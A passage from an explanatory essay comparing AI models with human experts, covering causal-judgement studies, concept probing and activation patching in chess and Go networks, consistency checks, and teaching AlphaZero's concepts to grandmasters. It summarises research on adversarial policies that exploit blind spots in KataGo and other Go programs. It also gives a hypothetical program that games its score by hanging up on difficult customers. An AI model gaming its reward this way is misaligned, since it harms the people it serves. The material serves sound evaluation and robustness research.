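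The formula also gives the probability of a cause given its effect. Suppose it rains half the time and the sprinkler is on half the time. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, the probability of rain is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 89%. If the sprinkler was on, the probability falls to 54%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Psychologists call this 35-point fall explaining away. The students' judgements fell by only about 10 points, while those of most language models fell by much more.

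People are also known to let news of one cause change their estimate of another, even when the two are independent. The stories state that rain and the sprinkler are independent, so if nobody has looked at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler is on should not change one's estimate of rain. The students' estimates changed anyway, but most of the language models' estimates hardly did.

The fitted parameters differed as well. Dettki and colleagues subtracted b from the average strength of the two causes to score how closely a person or model keeps to the causes in the story. The numbers above would give a score of 0.7. Most language models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1. The students apparently allowed more for causes that the story left out.

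Yet rank correlations between the models' judgements and the students' reached about 0.85. For example, both groups judged the effect more likely when more causes were present, which is sensible on almost any view of causation. A researcher who measured only the correlation could have concluded that the models reasoned much as people do.

Explaining away is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it first appears. If b and both strengths were 0.5, the formula would predict a fall of only about 6 points. A person who suspects that something else wet the lawn has less reason to change their mind about rain when they learn that the sprinkler was on. Some of the students' apparent bias may therefore come from allowing for other causes. Allowing for other causes cannot explain why the students let one cause affect their estimate of the other before they knew anything about the effect, because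 the formula treats the two causes as independent until the effect is known, whatever the parameters are.

The formula described most models well. To check that it was not just fitting quirks of particular questions, the researchers fitted it to 10 of the 11 kinds of question and used it to predict the remaining kind, repeating this for each one. Predictions were generally better when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers also replaced meaningful names with random strings and inserted irrelevant sentences. These changes barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's results but did affect those of many smaller or older models. No students answered the altered questions, so this test measures how stable a model's reasoning is but does not show whether people would have reacted the same way.

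The biggest doubt about the comparison is that the instructions did not say whether to consider causes outside the story. The students may have read the stories as descriptions of the world, while the models may have read them as exercises. If so, the parameters reflect differences in how they read the question as well as in how they reasoned, and adding a sentence to the instructions about outside causes might reduce the gap.

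### Gathering evidence and weighing it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, designed a game that separates choosing what evidence to collect from drawing a conclusion. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three show each colour half the time. A player presses one button per round for two to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and must then name the unusual button.

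Each red makes a button 1.8 times (0.9 / 0.5) as likely to be the unusual one, compared with a button nobody has pressed. Each green makes it only a fifth as likely. One green therefore outweighs two reds but not three, so a player who only counted reds would sometimes choose badly.

Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the language models played more than 55,000 games in total. People named the right button in about 61% of games, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best language model, GPT-5 mini, did roughly as well as people did on average, and the top quarter of people did about seven percentage points better.

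The researchers fitted a cognitive model with parameters for memory, strategy and bias. The memory parameter controls how much old evidence counts. At zero, every round counts equally. At 0.2, each new round reduces the weight of earlier evidence by a fifth, so after five more rounds it has only a third of its original weight. A negative value makes early evidence count more than late evidence. The strategy parameter controls how strictly choices follow the evidence. If the remembered evidence favours button A over button B by 4 to 1, a player with a strategy value of 1 chooses A four times as often as B, one with a value of 2 chooses it 16 times as often, and one with a value of 0 ignores the evidence. The bias parameters describe a preference for certain buttons whatever the evidence. (A further parameter measures how well players avoid unavailable buttons, but people's screens did not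 let them press those, so it cannot be used to compare people with models.)

When language models did more step-by-step reasoning before answering, their memory values generally moved towards zero and their final choices followed the evidence more closely. Both changes brought them closer to skilled human players, and some models drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people or better. However, the models were still worse than people at collecting evidence. Their choice of which button to press next depended less on what they had already seen, and skilled players were well ahead of every model.

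Splitting the task this way can show differences that total scores hide. GPT-5 mini and the average person succeeded about equally often, but that does not mean they were equally good at each part. Similarly, a model might choose the same treatment as a doctor when both have the same test results, but would have ordered different tests.

However, the shift towards human parameters does not quite establish human-like reasoning. A memory value of zero is also the correct value, so people and good models may both be close to it because it works. The undefended queen example has the same problem, but with choices instead of parameters. Parameters on which people depart from the best strategy are stronger evidence, especially if a model departs in the same direction and by a similar amount. Simulated players with the fitted parameters reproduced the main features of both groups' behaviour, so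 the formula summarises that behaviour well. Another mechanism could still produce the same behaviour, and finding out what happens inside a model requires evidence from its internal activations.

### Whether answers vary together

Two groups can give the same average answers even when the relationship between their answers differs. Suppose half the people in a survey score two questions 5 and 5, and the other half score them 1 and 1. A language model scores them 5 and 1 in half of its runs, and 1 and 5 in the rest. Both questions average 3 for people and for the model, but people who give one question a high score also give the other a high score, while the model always scores one high and the other low.

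Factor analysis looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, which psychologists often interpret as signs of a shared trait or attitude. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) compares six language models with people on a questionnaire about styles of humour, which is meant to measure four traits. The patterns were very consistent across different subsamples of people, but the models' patterns bore little resemblance to them. A related method for finding groups of questions did not recover all four traits from any model's answers.

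This is a good reason not to assume that the same score on the humour questionnaire means the same thing for a model as for a person. Researchers can apply the same check to expert ratings, though expert judgement is very different from answering a humour questionnaire. If psychiatrists who rate a reply as safe also tend to rate it as respectful, but a model's ratings of the two qualities are unrelated, the model is probably not using the scales as the psychiatrists do, even if its average ratings match theirs.

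## Looking for human concepts inside the model

Grandmasters explain moves using concepts such as an exposed king or a trapped bishop. Researchers can check whether a network represents these concepts by examining its activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving a position and producing a move. The network calculates these numbers in successive layers, each using the results of the layer before.

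### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations of one layer. The concept might be, for example, whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen.

1. The researcher runs the network on many thousands of positions and records the activations in one layer.
2. A short program labels each position "yes" or "no".
3. The researcher fits a linear classifier to most of the positions. Fitting changes only the classifier, never the network.
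4. The researcher tests the classifier on the remaining positions.
5. The researcher repeats the process with controls, such as the raw board in place of the activations, an untrained network, or random labels.

The classifier multiplies each activation z by a weight w, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b))

Controls are necessary because the input always contains the information that determines the answer. The positions of the pieces determine whether a player can take the queen, so a powerful enough classifier could work it out from the board alone. A linear classifier can compute very little by itself. Suppose the answer is "yes" for half the positions, and a linear probe is right 93% of the time on layer 10, 60% on the raw board and 62% on layer 10 of an untrained network. This would mean that training has taught the network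 to calculate the concept, or something that closely tracks it.

### What AlphaZero learned

Human concepts in a network that learned from human games might simply reflect its training data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, avoided this problem by probing AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. They labelled positions from 100,000 human games with 116 concepts they programmed themselves, and with the components of the formula an older version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. They fitted a separate probe for every concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training.

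The probes could detect whether the player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes on the tenth layer and later also accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation.

Most concepts became easier to read up to about the tenth layer and then levelled off. A few, including Stockfish's score for threats, peaked early and faded. The network may have used these and then discarded them, or stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed them.

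Training lasted a million steps, and many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000, when accuracy began to rise quickly. A longer version of the paper (2021) describes how well human concepts predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He also thought that it had learned about material first and king safety later.

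Some concepts remained hard to read, especially those involving pawns. The probes had a penalty that pushed most of their weights to zero, so they could miss a concept spread across many activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas people's became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, the unit used earlier for average surprisal. In their 135 recorded games from before 1800, it was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely, or 4.32 bits, and narrowed to about 3 bits.

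Separate training runs also produced networks with different preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. The networks from two of four runs strongly preferred a reply called the Berlin defence, and the other two preferred the more traditional reply. Experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but now regard it as sound. Yet when McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second run, the concepts had developed in much the same way as in the first. Networks with similar concepts can therefore make choices with quite different human probabilities.

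### What Go commentators mention

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took labels from people's comments on real games rather than from a chess engine, whose labels describe what programmers thought worth measuring. They collected 10,000 games of Go that volunteers had reviewed move by move for weaker players, and used the 9,524 games on full-sized boards, which had about 458,000 comments. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term.

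They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played like a fairly strong amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by playing against itself and was far stronger. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a position whose comment contained the term above one whose comment did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-taught network |
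|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than a control set of ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97, so terms that were easy to predict from one were easy to predict from the other, even though only one had learned from human games. This may partly reflect how commentators use the terms. They discuss a pincer when there is one on the board, but they often leave out an atari because both players can see it, and they also use "up" in its everyday senses.

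Tomlin and colleagues also used simple rules to label patterns such as walls and cuts directly from the board. Probes predicted these patterns much better than they predicted words from comments, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 compared with 0.68 and 0.70. The patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the words from later ones. Comments are noisier labels, but they are better evidence of what experienced players notice, so they are more useful for a comparison with experts.

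### Finding features without a list

The probes in both studies could find only concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. Monroe and colleagues used a newer method on Maia-3, their model that predicts human chess moves. They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of Maia-3's calculations using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked at the positions and squares where each feature was most active and tried to describe what these had in common.

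In one of the two layers they studied, they could describe 18 of the first 20 features. One is most active on squares from which the player's knight could give check. Another responds to an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back row. They could not describe several features in the other layer. They chose these two layers because both seemed easiest to interpret in early tests, so the success rate may be lower in other layers.

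Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not test whether changing a feature would change Maia-3's predictions. A description based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit weaker ones. Because Maia-3 learned from human games, these features are evidence about how an expert predictor works, but they don't show whether a self-taught engine would develop the same ones.

### Why a concept can be present and unused

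A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the concept. The network may carry information forward because it was in the input. For example, a probe can recover the number of pieces from any layer of AlphaZero, and even from the raw board. The probe may also have found something that correlates with the concept. If kings are usually safer once the queens are off the board, a probe for king safety could do quite well by detecting queens.

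Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, found an example in Leela Zero, a self-taught Go program. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and captures it at the edge, unless another of the defender's stones is in the way. Some of the network's activations, plotted on a board, appeared to play out the chase move by move. Du tested these activations and found that they had no effect on the network's judgement of ladders.

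Leela Zero's choice depended on a different set of activations in the first five layers. On average, it gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when a stone blocked it. Copying this one set of activations from a blocked board to a clear one produced 80% of that difference, measured in logarithms. But the activations barely changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, so "ladder" would have been the wrong name for them.

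### Changing the activations

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the network's representation of that concept and see whether its choice changes. One common method is activation patching, which Du used. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied it to the policy network of the chess engine Leela, without the engine's search, to find out whether the network looks ahead internally or relies only on patterns in the current position.

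Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn must capture it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing will happen on h4 until White's next turn.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives the knight move.
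2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the knight move is no longer attractive. Run the network on this altered position and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for h4 with those from the altered position.
4. Let the network finish its calculation and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

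Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also chose alterations that strongly affected Leela but barely affected the weaker network, to avoid testing simple pattern recognition. At one of the later layers, patching the destination square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison covered 61 squares, because it excluded the first move's destination and the altered square.

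They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Attention, the part of the network that passes information between squares, assigns a number to each connection. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just the number linking the later move's square to the first move's square to zero could reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also predict the player's following move with 92% accuracy.

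The probe and the interventions together are good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it does so in every position. Most of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not reply by capturing on the square of the first move. The result suggests that a network that makes predictions "without search", such as Maia-3, may still do some looking ahead inside its layers, although a test on Leela cannot show that Maia-3 does.

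### When another part of the network prevails

Later studies of Leela have made the picture more complicated. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, counting each player's moves separately, but with large differences between positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. (They also cite evidence of internal planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.)

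They fed the activations from each layer directly into the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. In the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used, look-ahead still worked much as before. Activations related to the later move still affected the probability of the correct first move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

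Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers' general preference for safe play was responsible. They tested this by steering the network, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The pattern they used made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adding random patterns had a much smaller effect.

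This is convincing evidence that caution affects the choice, but weaker evidence that caution alone overruled the correct move. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than stop caution from overruling correct moves. Puzzles reward aggression, so a bolder network should do better on them anyway. With enough search, the full engine found most of the moves that its network had dropped, so a test of the network alone may not explain what the whole program plays.

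### Combining the tests with the ranking

Suppose a predictor of expert moves gives a bishop sacrifice a probability of 60%, and experts say they would play it because it exposes the enemy king. The model under test gives the move 70%. When a researcher changes the activations that represent the exposed king, the model's probability falls to 20%. A random change of the same size lowers it only to 68%.

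When a move has a high human probability and the model causally uses a concept to choose it, that is good evidence that the model and the experts chose the move for related reasons. They may still reason differently, because the model may combine that concept with others that experts lack. The evidence is also one-sided because researchers can patch only the model. They have to infer what experts attend to from their comments, their teaching and their choices in diagnostic cases.

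If changing the concept had left the model's probability at 70%, the high human probability would show only that the model and the experts agreed. The model might have recognised a familiar pattern or reached the sacrifice by calculation. The researcher might also have changed the wrong activations, or the network might have another way to reach the same answer. It seems sensible to test several concepts before concluding that the model's reasons differ from the experts'. These tests should use the choice in question, because a concept that matters in one position may not matter in another.

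Now suppose the sacrifice has a human probability of only 0.02, but the model still chooses it because of the exposed king. The model is using a concept that experts know, though it may give that concept more weight than they would or see further ahead. Experts may find such a move easier to understand than one would expect from its rank. The move could still be bad, since a familiar concept can mislead a network, as caution apparently did in Leela. The researcher therefore also needs an estimate of the move's value.

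When a human would be unlikely to make the model's choice and no known concept seems to drive it, probes for human concepts may be the wrong tool, because AlphaZero also appears to have concepts that are absent from human games.

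## Investigating choices that experts would rarely make

When a model makes a choice that experts seem very unlikely to make, it may have discovered something, made a mistake, or exploited a flaw in its scoring. For example, a call-centre program that earns points for short calls could score well by hanging up on difficult customers. Alternatively, experts might often make the choice, but the expert predictor underestimates how often because it lacks search.

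A gap in the reference is the easiest explanation to check, so it makes sense to check it first. The researcher shows the case to experts who have not seen the model's choice and counts how many of them make it. Suppose the predictor gives the choice 1% and the researcher asks 40 experts. If 1% is correct, fewer than one panel in 100 will have three or more experts make that choice, so finding three would be good evidence that the predictor is wrong. Errors like this should be more common at the bottom of a ranking than elsewhere, because sorting choices by human probability puts the predictor's worst underestimates there.

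If experts really do avoid the choice, four further steps help to explain why the model made it:

1. Estimate its value by a method that does not depend on the model.
2. Look for contradictions in the model's answers to related cases.
3. Test whether the choice still works when an opponent has prepared for it, or when the measure of success changes.
4. Teach the strategy to experts and see whether they can use it in new cases.

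Each explanation should produce a different set of results:

| Test | Discovery | Mistake | Exploited flaw | Gap in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent value | High | Low | Low, though the model's own score is high | Similar to experts' other choices |
| Contradictions | Few | Often some | Often none | Few |
| Prepared opponent or new measure | Most of the advantage survives | The choice fails | The advantage disappears | The choice works as before |
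| Teaching experts | Some learn to use it | They find the error | They understand the trick but reject it | They already know it |

Real cases will be less clear-cut, because a discovery may be too complicated for anyone to learn, and a model's choices can be wrong even when they are consistent with each other.

### Checking value without the model

A model's own estimate of value is poor evidence that its choice was good, because the same error can produce both a bad choice and a high estimate of its value. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about attacks on Go programs, describes games in which an opponent surrounds a large group of the program's stones. The program does nothing to save the group, and its estimated chance of winning stays high for many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

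A second program may not be an independent check either. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same kind of attack works against several other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. If all of them give a strange move a high value, they may be making the same error. Agreement between programs of very different design is better evidence, and so are the results of games that other players finish from the position.

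That takes many games. In the earlier four-option example, D has a 58% chance of winning and A, the experts' favourite, has 52%. Suppose a researcher has strong players finish 400 games after each move, and the results match those figures exactly. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so D's six-point advantage could still be due to chance. With 2,000 games after each move, the margin would be about 3 points. The model under test should not play both sides, since it might miss the same good reply every time.

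### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes tell that two answers cannot both be right, even when they cannot tell whether either one is. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the figures is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test models on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. For each task, they chose rules that correct answers must obey, then looked for cases where the model's answers broke them.

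#### Chess positions

Most of the chess tests used Leela, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position should leave its value the same. If a player has only one legal move, for example, playing it cannot change who is winning. If Leela recommends a move, its rating of the position should stay about the same after the player makes that move, because the rating already assumes good play.

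| Change to the position | Positions tested | Value changed by more than 0.1 | Value changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

A change of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of winning chance if we ignore draws. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

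Large contradictions were rare. The boards without pawns probably make them look more common than they are in practice, because Fluri and colleagues generated those boards at random and masters seldom reach such positions. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

But an average over ordinary positions is a poor guide to the choices at the bottom of a ranking. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's contradictions worse found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random sampling did. Sorting recommendations by the probability that a human would choose them could also concentrate errors. The 0.03% in the table is about 120 positions out of 400,000. If half of those were among the 1,000 strangest recommendations, a reviewer who checked only those 1,000 would find a serious contradiction in 6% of them.

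#### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasting by two older OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked each model for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two figures should add up to 1. For GPT-4, the total was below 0.8 or above 1.2 in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers reworded a question in several ways, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points for 12.5% of questions. GPT-4 also forecast impossible changes, such as a men's 100-metre world record that got slower over the years.

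GPT-4 did far worse on Bayes' rule, which links two events A and B:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

It had a "strong" violation in 58.8% of these tests, almost as often as GPT-3.5-turbo (68.6%). However, the two sides of the equation did not have to differ by much, because the researchers took the square root of the difference and counted anything above 0.2. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4, A given B 0.6 and B given A 0.4, the two sides are 0.24 and 0.20. The difference is 0.04, and its square root is 0.2, which is already at the threshold. The figure for Bayes' rule is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

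Fluri and colleagues then instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rewording test had only 104 questions, so that rise may be chance. Still, the results gave no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction made the forecasts more consistent in general.

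#### Bail decisions

People disagree about whether a given suspect should get bail, but few would say that a longer criminal record should help. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the details of 1,560 real suspects and ten altered versions of each, with a better or worse record. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but changed its decision when the record was worse.

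Another of their legal tests suggests altering the details to which a model gives the most weight. The test used a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact with the most weight reversed half of the model's "no violation" predictions and 7% of the others.

To apply these checks to one unusual choice, a researcher can make several versions of the case that should have the same answer and see whether the model makes the same choice in all of them. A contradiction is a strong reason not to trust the choice, though it doesn't reveal which answer is wrong. Experts also contradict themselves, as the Novartis chemists did when they saw the same molecules twice, so a contradiction isn't evidence that the model is unlike an expert. Passing the checks is weaker evidence, because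 a model can make the same mistake in every version. For example, a chess program that always overvalues knights will still overvalue them after the colours are swapped.

### Opponents that exploit weaknesses

Adversarial policies in Go are programs that learn to beat one particular opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an early success against KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the attacker beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. KataGo misjudges the safety of certain groups of stones that form a ring, and the attacker has learned to create them. The attacker otherwise plays weak Go, and a novice can easily learn to defend against it. One of the researchers behind the original attack learned to carry it out without a computer's help and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

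Experts would rarely choose many of the attacker's moves, yet the moves nearly always beat KataGo. They would soon fail against a different opponent, so someone who judged them only by results against KataGo might mistake them for a discovery. A human would also be unlikely to leave the stones unrescued, as KataGo does, but that is simply a mistake. These two very different kinds of choice can occur in the same game, and the probability that a human would make them is not enough on its own to tell them apart.

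Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending KataGo-style programs:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers had added such positions to its training. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker, but a new attacker with a different trick beat a December 2023 network in 91% of games. Another attacker, which used a variation of the original trick, beat a stronger network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.
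- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender could beat all but the last of the attackers from those rounds. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of its games, with less than 5% of the computing power that the defender's training had used.
- **A different type of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's usual design with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. It remained vulnerable, so they suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that reason exactly as it does.

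The defences did make some attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that one attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo used a high level of search, but in only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times more. The latest network tested was from May 2024, so these results do not show how well Go programs in 2025 or 2026 resist new attacks. The earlier results are a reason for caution, since a defence that stopped every known attacker could still fail against a new one.

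Researchers can test a model's unusual choice by giving somebody time to find the best response to it. In Go, that could be a strong player or a program trained from the position after the move. A good new move may lose some of its advantage once opponents have studied it, because part of its early success came from surprise. If the whole advantage disappears, the move was a trap rather than an improvement. Outside games, where there may be no opponent, researchers can change the measure of success instead. For example, the call-centre program's scores would fall sharply if it earned points for solved problems.

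### Concepts that are missing from human games

A choice that passes all these tests may rest on knowledge that experts lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, and tried to teach it to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, was published in March 2025.

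Ordinary linear probes were not an option because they need examples that people have already labelled. AlphaZero's search supplied the examples instead. When AlphaZero rates one line of play above another, there is often a reason, which may be a concept.

1. They chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points better, enough to score about 61% against the other. A concept that explains the difference must have developed late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.
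2. They ran AlphaZero's search and took its preferred line, along with inferior lines that branched off at different points. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.
3. They recorded the network's activations at each step of every line.
4. They looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred line a higher total than the inferior lines at every step.

The last step is an optimisation problem:

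minimise the sum of |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred line and z⁻ is the list in an inferior one. The product v · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. For example, if z⁺ is (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ is (2, 3, 4), the weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3. The preferred line's total has to be higher by some margin, or a list of zero weights would satisfy every condition. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

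The resulting list, or concept vector, has no name or description. To find out what it might mean, the researchers looked for other positions in which the same weights separate good lines from bad ones. They used these positions as example puzzles for the concept, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

#### Choosing the layers

Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games with the same number from AlphaZero's games. They passed both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If two activations always rise and fall in proportion, they add only one direction.

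In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and about 5% higher, 8,269, for AlphaZero's. In layer 23, which helps select moves, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw positions had almost identical ranks, 730 and 728, so the differences did not arise simply because AlphaZero's games contained a wider variety of positions. The researchers therefore searched layers 19 and 23 for new concepts.

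Rank is an informal and rough stand-in for the number of concepts, because the network may vary in more directions than it uses. The human positions also show only what grandmasters played, not everything they know, so a plan that they understand but rarely get the chance to use could look as if it were missing from human chess.

#### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the concept vectors were of no use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues used earlier versions of AlphaZero as students to find the useful ones. For each concept, they chose the latest version whose first choice matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of test puzzles. This version could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the puzzles, then tested it on the others.

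This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts shown in the reported results, 50 passes through a small set of puzzles brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain did not come just from imitating a stronger player.

They then gave each remaining concept a novelty score. They took the k most important directions from the human positions, rebuilt the concept vector from them as closely as possible, and measured the error. They did the same with k directions from AlphaZero's positions:

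novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty score would be 0.08. A concept passed only if its novelty score was positive for every tested value of k. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

The novelty test seems the weaker of the two filters. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games unsurprisingly tend to describe them better. A positive score could mean that people have never had the concept, or that they know it but use it less often.

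### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The study's four participants were current or former world champions. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random.

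| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal prints the last improvement as 6%, but the counts work out to about 9 percentage points. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

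One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour weakened the pawns around Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, without immediate compensation. White stands better with Black's pawn on its new square but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original one.

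Players often provoke weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice a queen, so each part of this plan is familiar, but the combination is not, especially the long wait for compensation. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the total value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first, and two of four new ones after studying. Another plan for the same concept included a pawn advance that the grandmaster called "not natural".

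#### How much the study establishes

The sample is small. The overall gain of 22 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points if all the puzzles were independent, but groups of puzzles share a concept and a solver, so the true margin could be wider.

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 according to the journal article, which looks too small. Given this mix of changes and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts cannot be less than about 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

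The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to expect a strange move. Schut and colleagues reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway. But their test with people had no control group for this problem, unlike their test with student networks. A stronger design would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then attempt the same final test.

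The researchers counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the study measures whether people learned to choose as AlphaZero does. AlphaZero's strength makes its moves a reasonable standard, but the study has no independent check on their value, and nobody tested whether the participants later won more games.

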